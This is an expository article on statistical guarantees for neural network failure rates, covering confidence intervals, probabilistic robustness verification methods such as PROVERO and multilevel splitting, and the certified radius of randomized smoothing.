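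Here the required number of tests grows with 1/p. To show at 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, an engineer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead, the engineer would need about 1.5 trillion.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of failures. After k failures in n tests, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ. To find it, a computer solves

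Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. Three failures in 1,000 tests give an upper limit of about 0.0077 at 95% confidence, more than twice the observed rate of 0.003. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, the zero-failure case.

Both results above are one-sided, so they limit how high p can be but allow it to be as low as zero. A two-sided interval also gives a lower limit and usually divides δ equally between the two ends. For 3 failures in 1,000, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.0006 to 0.0087. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided limit of 0.0077 because it uses only half of δ, or 2.5%. Someone who worries only about an unsafe model can use the whole δ on the upper limit, but must decide this before seeing the data.

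### Error bars that are only approximate

Many published error bars look like these guarantees but rest on the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the average of independent measurements follows a normal distribution more and more closely as n grows. With f as the observed failure rate, the usual 95% interval is

f ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/n).

A result of this kind is asymptotic, meaning it describes the limit as the sample size grows. Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson interval are finite-sample results, which hold at the actual sample size n.

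The difference matters most when failures are rare. If a test finds no failures, f is 0 and the interval is 0 ± 0, which implies that the model never fails. Suppose the true p is 0.001 and we run 1,000 tests. The model has about a 37% chance of passing them all, and the interval is then wrong. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains p only about 63% of the time.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the shortfall by simulation. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 80,000 small test sets of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is much larger near 0 and 1, where safety engineers want their results to be, but the 92.5% figure doesn't show this because it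 averages over all accuracies equally.

The bootstrap has the same weakness. It draws many new samples of size n from the observed results, with replacement, and reports the range that contains most of their averages. If the original sample has no failures, neither does any new sample, and the interval again collapses to zero. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the bootstrap's coverage also fell well short of its stated level. Intervals from a fitted tail, like CLEVER's endpoint, are also asymptotic.

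The Wilson interval is also an approximation, but it avoids the collapse by calculating the expected spread from each candidate value of p instead of from f. The table compares one-sided 95% upper limits on p.

| Method | 0 failures in 1,000 | 3 failures in 1,000 | Proven at n = 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0030 | 0.0077 | yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.0387 | 0.0417 | yes |
| Wilson | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | no |
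| Normal approximation | 0 | 0.0058 | no |
| Bootstrap | 0 | 0.0060 | no |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. Clopper–Pearson is cautious. Even a run without failures gives an upper limit of 0.0030, so the limit is never wrong for a model with a smaller p, although the stated confidence is only 95%. The Wilson limit is correct closer to 95% of the time on average, but only because it is correct less often than that for some values of p. If p is 0.0028, about 6% of runs have no failures and give a limit of 0.0027, which is too low. This hardly matters for comparing benchmark scores, but it does if someone has promised that at most 5% of reports will be wrong whatever the true p.

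### What the 95% refers to

The theorem doesn't support concluding from 1,000 clean tests that there is a 95% probability that the model's p is below 0.003.

Jerzy Neyman explained what a confidence level means in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability* (1937), which laid the foundations for confidence intervals. The statistician performs an experiment, calculates two limits, and states that the unknown quantity lies between them. If the confidence level is 99%, about 99% of these statements are correct in the long run. Neyman then asks whether, once a sample has given limits of, say, 1 and 2, the quantity lies between them with probability 99%. His answer is "obviously in the negative", because the quantity is a constant that either lies between 1 and 2 or does not.

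The long run need not consist of repetitions of the same experiment. Neyman points out that a statistician may face a thousand different problems, with a different unknown quantity in each, and will still be right in about 99% of them. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, repeats the point for statistical tests, because he kept hearing colleagues claim that error rates only make sense for repetitions of one problem. His reading is therefore useful to a laboratory that tests each model only once. If it tests a thousand models and reports a 95% bound for each, it can expect no more than about 50 of the bounds to be false, though it can't tell which ones. Neyman called this approach "inductive behavior", in which the statistician adopts a rule for acting on data and knows how often the rule will lead to errors.

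The confidence level can be far from the probability that a particular bound is true. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests on each of 10,000 models. Sound models fail on one input in a million, and faulty ones on four in a thousand. A faulty model has a 1.8% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, in which case the laboratory reports a false upper bound of 0.003. After one or more failures, the Clopper–Pearson limit is at least 0.0047, so every other report is true.

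If 1,000 of the 10,000 models are faulty, about 18 of them pass every test, along with nearly all of the 9,000 sound ones, so only 0.2% of the clean results have a false bound. If 9,900 are faulty, about 180 of them pass every test, along with at most 100 sound models, so 64% of the clean results have a false bound. The guarantee holds in both cases, because false bounds make up 0.2% and 1.8% of all 10,000 reports, well under 5%. But the chance that a clean result has a false bound depends on how common faulty models are, which the test does not measure.

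### The case against confidence intervals

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, argue that a theory that cannot answer this question is of little use to scientists. They call treating the 95% as the probability that one computed interval contains the truth the "fundamental confidence fallacy". They also reject taking a narrow interval as a sign of precise knowledge, or the values inside an interval as the likely ones.

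Their main example is a lost submarine, 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and rescuers must use them to locate the hatch. The interval between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval, because each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so they come from opposite sides half the time. If the bubbles are 9 metres apart, they must have come from opposite sides, and the interval is certain to contain the hatch. If they are half a metre apart, the interval looks precise, but only about 5% of such intervals contain the hatch. The 50% is a correct average over all pairs of bubbles, but it is misleading for any rescuer who can see how far apart they are.

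The misreading is common. *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* describes a survey in which researchers and students saw six false statements about confidence intervals and endorsed three on average. Experience with statistics made no apparent difference. Miller and Ulrich objected that respondents might have understood the statements in a different, correct sense. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that the survey data do not support this, and that the correct sense only restates the definition without indicating where the unknown quantity lies. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* finds the misreading in every population studied, including people with long experience.

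Morey and colleagues disagree with Neyman about purpose, not mathematics. Neyman wanted to control how often a rule leads to false statements, while they want to know what to believe after seeing the data. Neyman himself rejected the same misreading.

### Bayesian intervals and their prior

Bayesian statistics does give the probability that a particular model is safe. The engineer first chooses a prior, a probability distribution that expresses her beliefs about p before the test. Using Bayes' theorem, she multiplies the prior at each value of p by the probability of the observed results given that value, then rescales the product so that it adds up to 1. The result is the posterior distribution. An interval that contains 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval, and the engineer may say that, given her prior, p lies inside it with 95% probability.

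If the prior is uniform, so that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the posterior after k failures in n tests is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. After 1,000 tests without failure, 95% of the posterior probability lies below 0.0030, which is almost exactly the zero-failure bound. The two methods also agree to within rounding for three failures. So if the engineer accepts the uniform prior, the worst problems in the submarine example do not arise for simple failure counts.

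She may have good reason not to. A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the model fails on more than half of all inputs and only a 0.3% chance that p is below 0.003, which is a strange view of a model being considered for certification. Another engineer might have a prior equivalent to a million earlier tests without failure. After the same 1,000 tests, he would report a bound of about 0.000003, almost entirely because of his prior. In the laboratory with 10,000 models, the share of faulty models is the prior, and changing it raised the probability of a false bound from 0.2% to 64%.

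Neyman objected to priors because the unknown quantity is usually a constant, which has no distribution, and because even when it has a distribution, nobody knows what that distribution is. His 1977 paper describes a case where only the second objection applies. A clinic measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients, so the true values form a distribution, and knowing it would improve every estimate. But the clinic sees only imperfect measurements and would have to work out the distribution from them. A laboratory that tests many models is in the same position, because it sees failure counts and never p.

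Morey and colleagues accept that a credible interval depends on its prior and ask researchers to report the prior with it. This dependence seems acceptable for a buyer who has to decide about one model, because the interval answers her question. But if the developer chooses the prior, an optimistic choice can lower the reported bound without any additional tests. The developer has no similar way to lower a Clopper–Pearson limit, as long as the laboratory fixes the number of tests in advance and reports every result.

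### Vacuous bounds and accurate guesses

A valid bound can be too loose to be useful. If a model answers 7 of 10 test questions correctly, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true accuracy between 0.27 and 1.13 at 95% confidence. The upper limit is vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing, because accuracy cannot exceed 1. Similarly, two tests without failure give an upper bound on the failure probability p of ln(20)/2, or about 1.5. Solving the exact equation (1 − p)² = 0.05 gives 0.78, which is not vacuous but is probably still too high to justify using the model.

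Morey and colleagues give an extreme example, a valid 50% procedure that uses only which of two measurements is larger. If the first is larger, it reports that the unknown quantity could be any number; otherwise it reports an empty interval. A testing laboratory could design a similar 95% procedure by rolling a twenty-sided die and reporting "p is between 0 and 1" unless it lands on 20. A reader therefore can't judge a procedure's quality from its confidence level alone. Neyman's theory ranks valid procedures by how often they exclude false values, and by this standard the die is as bad as possible.

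Even a reasonable proven bound can be much further from the truth than a good heuristic estimate. On image C, noise with σ = 3 causes an error only if the score drops by five standard deviations, so the true failure probability is about 3 in 10 million. An engineer who draws 1,000 noise vectors will almost certainly see no failure and report a bound of 0.003, ten thousand times the true probability. The engineer could instead take the mean and standard deviation of the same 1,000 scores, assume a normal distribution, and calculate the probability of a score below zero. This heuristic estimate will usually be within a factor of four of the truth.

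The heuristic works because the classifier is linear and the noise is Gaussian. Suppose a network gives the same scores except in a thin region where it errs, and 0.2% of noise vectors land in that region. There is about a 13.5% chance that all 1,000 draws miss it. If they do, the heuristic again gives about 3 in 10 million, which is roughly seven thousand times too low, while the bound of 0.003 still holds.

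## What can random testing prove about failures near an input?

The bounds for counted failures also work for a single input, as in the noise tests on image B. An engineer draws n independent disturbances from a reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a ball of radius r, adds each one separately to the input, and counts the errors. The Clopper–Pearson limit then bounds the local failure probability p, the chance that another disturbance from the same distribution causes an error. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "adversarial density" for the share of disturbed inputs around an image that are adversarial examples. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) also estimates the chance that a random disturbance causes a misclassification.

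The bound holds for any model because each test is like flipping a coin that lands on "error" with probability p. The model can even be random, as long as nothing it computes in one test affects another.

### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

An adversarial example can be very close to an input even when p is tiny. Suppose the input is a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, and the engineer draws disturbances uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius r around it. If the decision boundary near the image is flat and lies at a distance of r/10, an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change only one tenth as large as the disturbances in the test.

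A random disturbance rarely points that way. Its length is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions, so its component in any one of them has a standard deviation of about r/55, or 1.8% of the radius. The boundary is therefore about 5.5 standard deviations away. The exact failure probability in d dimensions is the share of the ball's volume beyond the boundary,

p = ∫ (from 0.1 to 1) (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) dt / ∫ (from −1 to 1) (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) dt,

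which is about 1.4 in 100 million for d = 3,072. A million draws will produce 0.014 failures on average, so there is a 98.6% chance of seeing none. The engineer then reports that p is below 0.000003 at 95% confidence. Her report is correct, and the adversarial example at r/10 is still there.

The table keeps the boundary at r/10 and changes only the number of dimensions.

| Input | Dimensions | p | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
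|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel image | 4 | 42% | 6 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.25% | about 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.0000014% | about 220 million |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | about 10⁻³³⁰ | about 10³³¹ |

Uniform draws also almost never test small disturbances. In 3,072 dimensions, half of all draws lie in the outermost 0.023% of the radius, and the chance of a draw shorter than r/2 is 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. A model that erred on every disturbance shorter than r/2 and on no longer one would pass any such test of practical size. Repeating the test at several smaller radii would expose this fault, but the flat boundary would remain hard to find until r came much closer to the boundary's distance.

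Ranking two models by failure probability can give the opposite order from ranking them by minimum distortion. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two classifiers. The first has a more distant nearest adversarial example than the second, but its region of wrong answers is larger and covers most of the ball around the input.

### Why no finite sample bounds the worst case

More samples lower the bound on p but never turn it into a bound on the minimum distortion. Take any procedure that tests a million random disturbances and clears a perfectly robust model in 95% of its runs. Now suppose a second model is identical except that it errs in a tiny region near the image, which each draw hits with probability 10⁻¹². The million draws hit this region with a probability of at most one in a million. If they all miss it, both models give the same outputs, so the procedure reaches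 the same verdict. It therefore wrongly clears the second model in at least 94.9999% of its runs. The region can be as close to the image as we like, and for any larger number of draws we can choose a smaller region.

Ruling out a small failure region that the samples miss requires an assumption about the model. A known Lipschitz constant L for the margin g is enough, because g(x₀)/L is a sound lower bound on the minimum distortion, and computing it takes a single run of the model. Samples can in principle improve this bound. If every point of the ball lies within a distance s of some tested point, the margin anywhere in the ball is at least the lowest tested margin minus Ls. But covering a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius r takes at least 2³⁰⁷² balls of radius r/2, so in practice the guarantee comes almost entirely from L. Cohen and colleagues note that computing the local Lipschitz constant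 is intractable for general neural networks. CLEVER estimates L from samples, so it can also miss a small region. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the model with an averaged version.

### PROVERO's test against a threshold

An engineer often needs to know only whether p is below some acceptable level, which can take far fewer samples than estimating p. Baluta and colleagues built a tool called PROVERO for this purpose. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin ε and a failure chance δ, and the tool guarantees that

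- if p ≤ θ, it answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if p > θ + ε, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

If p lies between θ and θ + ε, neither guarantee applies, so a "yes" is evidence only that p is at most θ + ε. Some of the paper's experiments use θ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001. In those experiments, a "yes" is evidence only that the failure probability is at most 0.0011, which is eleven times the threshold θ.

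The tool saves samples by trying easy questions first. Its basic test distinguishes p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂ using

n = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²

samples. Separating 0.15 from 0.25 at δ = 0.01 takes about 875 samples, while separating 0.1 from 0.101 takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore starts with wide intervals on either side of the threshold. If a test shows that p is well below θ, it stops with "yes", and if p is well above θ + ε, it stops with "no". Otherwise it halves the intervals and tries again. It divides δ by the largest number of tests it might run, so the chance of an error across all of them stays below δ.

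With θ = 0.1, ε = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to answer "no". Baluta and colleagues compare it with a method that estimates p to within ε/2, whatever the value of p. That method needs over 55 million samples, which they estimate would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics card for one large network.

PROVERO gave a definite answer for over 95% of the tasks on 33 digit classifiers and over 98% of those on five large image classifiers with about 15 to 50 million hidden units. The deterministic verifier ERAN timed out on all five large networks. On the digit classifiers, ERAN failed to decide more than half of the inputs once the ℓ∞ size exceeded 0.05. PROVERO, which solves an easier problem, decided most of these cases.

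At θ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, PROVERO took 80,424 samples on average on the digit tasks, 687 times fewer than the comparison method. But the comparison method uses more samples than it needs when failures are rare. An exact binomial calculation shows that an engineer could meet both guarantees with 10,600 samples, less than a seventh of PROVERO's average, by passing the model if at most four of them fail.

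Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest disturbance size at which the tool still returns "yes" for θ = 0.001, which they call the adversarial hardness. Across their networks, its average correlation with the smallest successful disturbance was 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. For Inception-v3, the correlations were only 0.58 and 0.49. A flat boundary would produce a perfect correlation, because the hardness would then be a fixed multiple of the minimum distortion. In a 3,072-dimensional ℓ2 ball that multiple is about 18, so the hardness can help to rank models but would be far too large as a safety margin. Baluta and colleagues caution that the two quantities are different.

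### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

Plain sampling needs too many samples to estimate a p of 10⁻⁸ or less. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a measure of how close a disturbed image is to failure, such as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The model fails when this difference reaches zero.

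1. Draw 10,000 disturbances from the reference distribution and compute the score for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the scores reach, and discard the other disturbances.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk of 1,000 small steps. The walk rejects any step that would take the score below the level, and its acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed like draws from the reference distribution that happen to lie above the level.
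5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero. Multiply the fractions that survived each round to get the estimate of p.

In the 3,072-dimensional example, the first level would keep disturbances that move at least 2.3% of the radius towards the boundary. The threshold would rise to 4.2% at the second level and about 9.4% at the seventh. If about 14% of the disturbances in a final round cross the boundary, the estimate of p is 0.1⁷ × 0.14, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. This takes about 70 million runs of the model. Plain sampling would need about 7 billion to estimate the same p with a standard error of 10%.

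Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had settled 500 properties of this network, 172 of which had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and estimated a zero probability of failure for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed eight of the rarest counterexamples. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On a network with about 2 million parameters that sorts photographs into 100 classes, the splitting estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare.

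The method can also show how robustness changes during training. Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist ℓ∞ disturbances of up to 0.1. Its failure probability also fell for disturbances of size 0.2, but for size 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data.

Any counterexample the method finds is real, but its estimate of p has no proven error bound. Webb and colleagues cite a theorem that the estimate is correct on average if the draws at every level are perfect and the scores have a continuous distribution, but they acknowledge that a random walk of finite length does not produce perfect draws. Suppose the scores rise gently to a peak below zero, while all the failures lie in a narrow spike somewhere else. The method will probably discard the samples around the spike in the first few rounds and move the rest towards the peak. Repeated runs would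 then give nearly the same wrong estimate, so the very small error bars that Webb and colleagues obtained from 30 runs cannot rule this out. Cohen and colleagues considered using the method but decided against it because it "appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees". Baluta and colleagues make the same criticism.

Under ideal conditions, splitting can have a finite-sample guarantee. Suppose each step replaces only the lowest-scoring of N samples with a fresh draw from the inputs that score higher. If these draws are exact and independent and no two scores are equal, the number of steps until all N samples are failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). For N = 100 and p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, this is only about 1,810 steps with a standard deviation of 43, which determines p to within a factor of about 2.3 at 95% confidence. However, nobody knows how to draw exactly from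 the inputs that score above a given level on a neural network.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turn splitting into a hypothesis test in which a network counts as locally robust if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level. They claim guarantees that are non-asymptotic in the sample size, which answers the objection in principle, but an engineer who relies on any guarantee for splitting still has to check how good the replacement draws are. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) proposes a more efficient estimator that also uses the network's gradients, which earlier rare-event methods had ignored.

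### Segmentation and object detection

Some models produce many outputs that all have to be right. A segmentation network, for instance, assigns a class to every pixel to separate road from pavement or a lung from the tissue around it. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels. If an engineer certifies each pixel separately and adds up the chances of error, each chance must be below about 4 in 100 million to keep the total below 1%.

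Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, avoid this by using conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the method reduces the whole output to one number. For each of n random disturbances, it computes the largest deviation of any class score at any pixel from a reference value, after suitable scaling. It then takes the j-th smallest of these n numbers as a limit. The share of all possible disturbances that stay within the limit varies from sample to sample, and if no two numbers are equal it follows a Beta distribution with parameters j and n + 1 − j. The engineer can therefore choose n and j so that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share q of all possible disturbances exceeds the limit. If she uses the largest number (j = n), then δ = (1 − q)ⁿ, as in the zero-failure calculation. With n = 1,000, she can then be 95% confident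 that at most 0.3% of all possible disturbances exceed the limit, however many pixels there are.

The limit gives a range for every class score. A pixel counts as robust if the range for its original class lies entirely above the range for every other class. If the ranges overlap, its status is unknown. A single limit for all pixels makes these ranges wide, so Hashemi and colleagues first approximate the network's outputs by points inside a convex region built from sampled outputs. The conformal step then has to cover only the approximation error, which is usually much smaller than the outputs. An earlier version trained a small network as the approximation and ran out of time or memory when the disturbances affected too many pixels. The newer method handles disturbances of the entire image, and Hashemi and colleagues apply it to street scenes and medical scans. They describe the disturbed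 images as adversarial examples, but the guarantee covers only disturbances drawn from the chosen distribution.

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studies object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, proposes many boxes and then discards those that overlap a more confident box of the same class. A small disturbance can make an object disappear from the output. Liu and colleagues say that even simple deterministic range calculations may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for colour images of 640 by 640 pixels.

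They use one batch of random disturbances to find the typical spread of each output, then a second batch to find the smallest factor by which they must stretch all these spreads to contain every sampled output. This is a scenario method, which solves an optimisation problem for a random sample of its constraints and then bounds the chance that a new constraint fails. Their theorem requires

n ≥ (2/q) ln(1/δ) + 2 + (2/q) ln(2/q)

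disturbances in the second batch, which is 1,983 for q = δ = 0.01. Since the factor is just the largest of n numbers, the zero-failure calculation shows that 459 would be enough.

The method then uses exact optimisation to check whether the detector keeps the object for every output in the resulting region. If not, it removes parts of the region that the network probably cannot reach and tries again. A positive result means that, at the stated confidence, the unmodified detector still finds the object under at least a fraction 1 − q of disturbances. Plain counting can prove the same kind of bound. If the detector keeps the object under 459 random disturbances in a row, then at 99% confidence, at most 1% of disturbances make the detector lose it. The region is more informative because the engineer can check it for other properties without new samples.

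*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, a method that estimates the range of each unit in the network from random inputs. It passes these ranges to a deterministic verifier that normally computes wider, proven ones. A 1942 theorem by Samuel Wilks limits the share of inputs that fall outside a sampled range. Marzari and colleagues note that it doesn't limit how far outside they fall, so they add bounds based on extreme value theory. They report certified disturbance sizes up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers, with at least 99% confidence.

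These larger sizes need caution because they depend on an assumption about how each unit's values behave near their extremes. By the hidden-region argument above, no sample can support a claim about every disturbance without some assumption about the network. Sampled ranges can also be far too narrow. If a unit adds up 3,072 pixels, and each pixel varies independently and uniformly within the ℓ∞ limit, a million samples reach only about 5% of the unit's true range, and the extrapolation would have to supply the other 95%.

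### Computing p without sampling

For small enough networks, a computer can bound the failure probability p with certainty. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) extends the case-splitting of deterministic verifiers to probabilities. For example, suppose a network takes one input x, drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, and outputs 1 − ReLU(x). If an output of zero or less counts as a failure, the network fails when x is at least 1, so p is 1/3.

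When x can be positive or negative, a verifier has to enclose the ReLU between straight lines, for example x below and (x + 3)/2 above. With the lower line in place of the ReLU, the output is 1 − x, which is zero or less for a third of the inputs. With the upper line, it is (−1 − x)/2, which is zero or less for two thirds of them. This proves only that p lies between 1/3 and 2/3. BaB-prob then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is negative, the output is 1 and the network never fails. If x is positive, the output is exactly 1 − x, and the failures make up a third of all inputs. Adding the two cases gives exactly p = 1/3.

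In a larger network, BaB-prob keeps splitting the case with the widest gap until it can decide whether p is above or below the required level. Wang and Tsiotras prove that this always gives the right answer for ReLU networks. They report that in tests, including some on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, it clearly outperforms earlier methods for inputs of medium to high dimension. The proof assumes the computer can calculate the probability that a set of linear conditions holds. Wang and Tsiotras consider this easy for Gaussian inputs, though with many conditions it usually takes numerical integration. For other distributions, they suggest integration or random sampling, but sampling would bring back sampling error.

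Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, instead cut the input space into boxes and use a deterministic verifier to label each box as entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided. Under Gaussian noise, a simple formula gives the probability of landing in a given box. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on p, and adding the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. The program keeps cutting the most probable undecided box until the gap between the bounds is small enough. It uses random samples to decide where to cut, but an unlucky sample can only slow the program down, because the proof for each box does not depend on the samples.

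The paper's benchmarks include a rocket lander controller and ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each. This approach generally can't handle images, because splitting the range of each of an image's 3,072 input values once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The table compares what each method proves, where q is the largest share of failing disturbances that the engineer accepts. Only a proof that p is exactly zero could come close to ruling out an adversarial example, and even then errors could remain at a single point or on a thin surface, because these have zero probability.

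| Method | What it proves | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | p is below a calculated limit | confidence 1 − δ |
| PROVERO, after a "yes" | p is at most θ + ε | confidence 1 − δ |
| Splitting by Webb and colleagues | the counterexamples it finds are real | certain, but the estimate of p has no bound |
| Conformal method for segmentation | all pixels marked robust keep their class together, except under a share q of disturbances | confidence 1 − δ |
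| Scenario method for YOLO | the detector keeps the object, except under a share q of disturbances | confidence 1 − δ |
| BaB-prob | p is above or below a required level | certain for ReLU networks, if the probabilities are exact |
| Probabilistic hulls | p lies in a calculated interval | certain under Gaussian noise |

### Is failure probability the right target?

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have an acceptable level of risk. A network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and it will probably be too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to put it on the road, and knowing that it can't be verified doesn't help with that decision. Marzari and colleagues add that a deterministic verifier counts one bad input against a region as much as a large unsafe area. Baluta and colleagues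 point to proposals for road safety standards that would require sufficiently low failure rates from a car's perception system.

The objection to random testing is that an attacker doesn't choose disturbances at random. In the 3,072-dimensional example, random noise takes about 70 million attempts on average to cause an error. An attacker with access to the gradient needs one step, because on a flat boundary the gradient points at the nearest adversarial example. Webb and colleagues accept this objection. They write that if there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and their method may miss counterexamples altogether.

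So the disagreement is largely about where the disturbances come from. If they come from sensor noise, what matters is p, the probability that a random disturbance causes a failure. A proven bound on p is then more useful than knowing the smallest distortion that causes a failure, because random noise would almost never produce that distortion. But even a p of 10⁻³⁰ doesn't protect a system that strangers can probe and manipulate, since they can search for the rare inputs that fail.

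Even a very small p can matter under natural noise, because a system may process many inputs. If every frame carried a risk of 1.4 in 100 million, a camera that records 30 frames per second would produce an error about once every 28 days. A fleet of 10,000 cars with one such camera each would produce one roughly every four minutes.

Natural disturbances can also shift an image in a damaging direction. Independent noise with σ = 3 rarely causes an error on image A, but a cloud that darkens all four pixels by slightly more than 3 always does.

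## How can random samples certify the worst case?

Random samples alone cannot rule out an adversarial example near an input, so randomized smoothing changes the model. The new model runs the original on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. A small region of errors near the input can change only a few of these votes. A theorem converts the winning answer's share of the votes into a radius around the input within which the answer can't change.

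### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The base classifier f is the original model, usually a neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give for x + e, where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel. The hit rate at x, p_A, is the probability that f gives that class for x + e.

Smoothing does not change the four-pixel classifier's output. The classifier's boundary is flat and Gaussian noise is symmetric, so more than half of an image's noisy copies fall on the same side of the boundary as the image. A neural network's boundary bends, so g and f can disagree. For example, suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f returns "dark" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "bright" elsewhere. At 0, f returns "dark", but 54% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so g returns "bright".

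Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first certified radius for Gaussian smoothing, using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how to limit what a published statistic reveals about any one person. Their radius was smaller than necessary, as was a later one by Li and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest radius that the hit rate alone can support. The difference can be large. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two CIFAR-10 models with almost the same accuracy, 81.6% and 81.1%. At a radius of 0.05, the standard smoothing certificate covers 75.8% of the test images, while the certificate from differential privacy covers 51.7%. The two models also use different noise, so the choice of theorem may not explain the whole gap.

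### From a probability to a radius

For two classes, the theorem says that g returns the same class for every input at an ℓ2 distance from x of less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

provided that p_A is above one half. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, because 97.7% of a normal distribution lies below two standard deviations above its mean.

On image A, the hit rate under noise with σ = 3 is 97.7%, so R = 3 × 2 = 6, which equals the minimum distortion.

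The proof asks which base classifier would be the worst one with a given hit rate.

1. Take any change d. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + d form an identical cloud, shifted by d. The base classifier returns class A on a share p_A of the original cloud. How small could its share of the shifted cloud be?
2. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original cloud is exp(d·(z − x)/σ² − ‖d‖²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of d, and it grows with that distance.
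3. The worst base classifier therefore returns class A where the ratio is lowest, on just enough points to make up a share p_A of the original cloud. These points fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to d, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. So the worst base classifier is linear. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to find the best test between two hypotheses.
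4. The shifted cloud's centre is closer to that boundary by ‖d‖, so class A keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/σ). This is more than half exactly when ‖d‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For instance, with σ = 0.5 and a hit rate of 99%, class A keeps at least 91% of the votes after any change of size 0.5 and at least 63% after any of size 1.0. Its guaranteed share falls to 50% at a change of size 1.163.

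The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may have any size or structure and may even be random. It covers every change up to size R, including the worst one, so the samples don't have to find that change. The only unknown is p_A, an ordinary probability that an engineer can bound by counting outcomes in the samples.

This is why the smoothed classifier does not err right next to x, even though the base classifier may have a hidden region of errors there. Suppose noise around x lands in such a region with probability 10⁻¹². By the theorem, errors from that region cannot make up a majority of the votes at any input within about 7σ of x.

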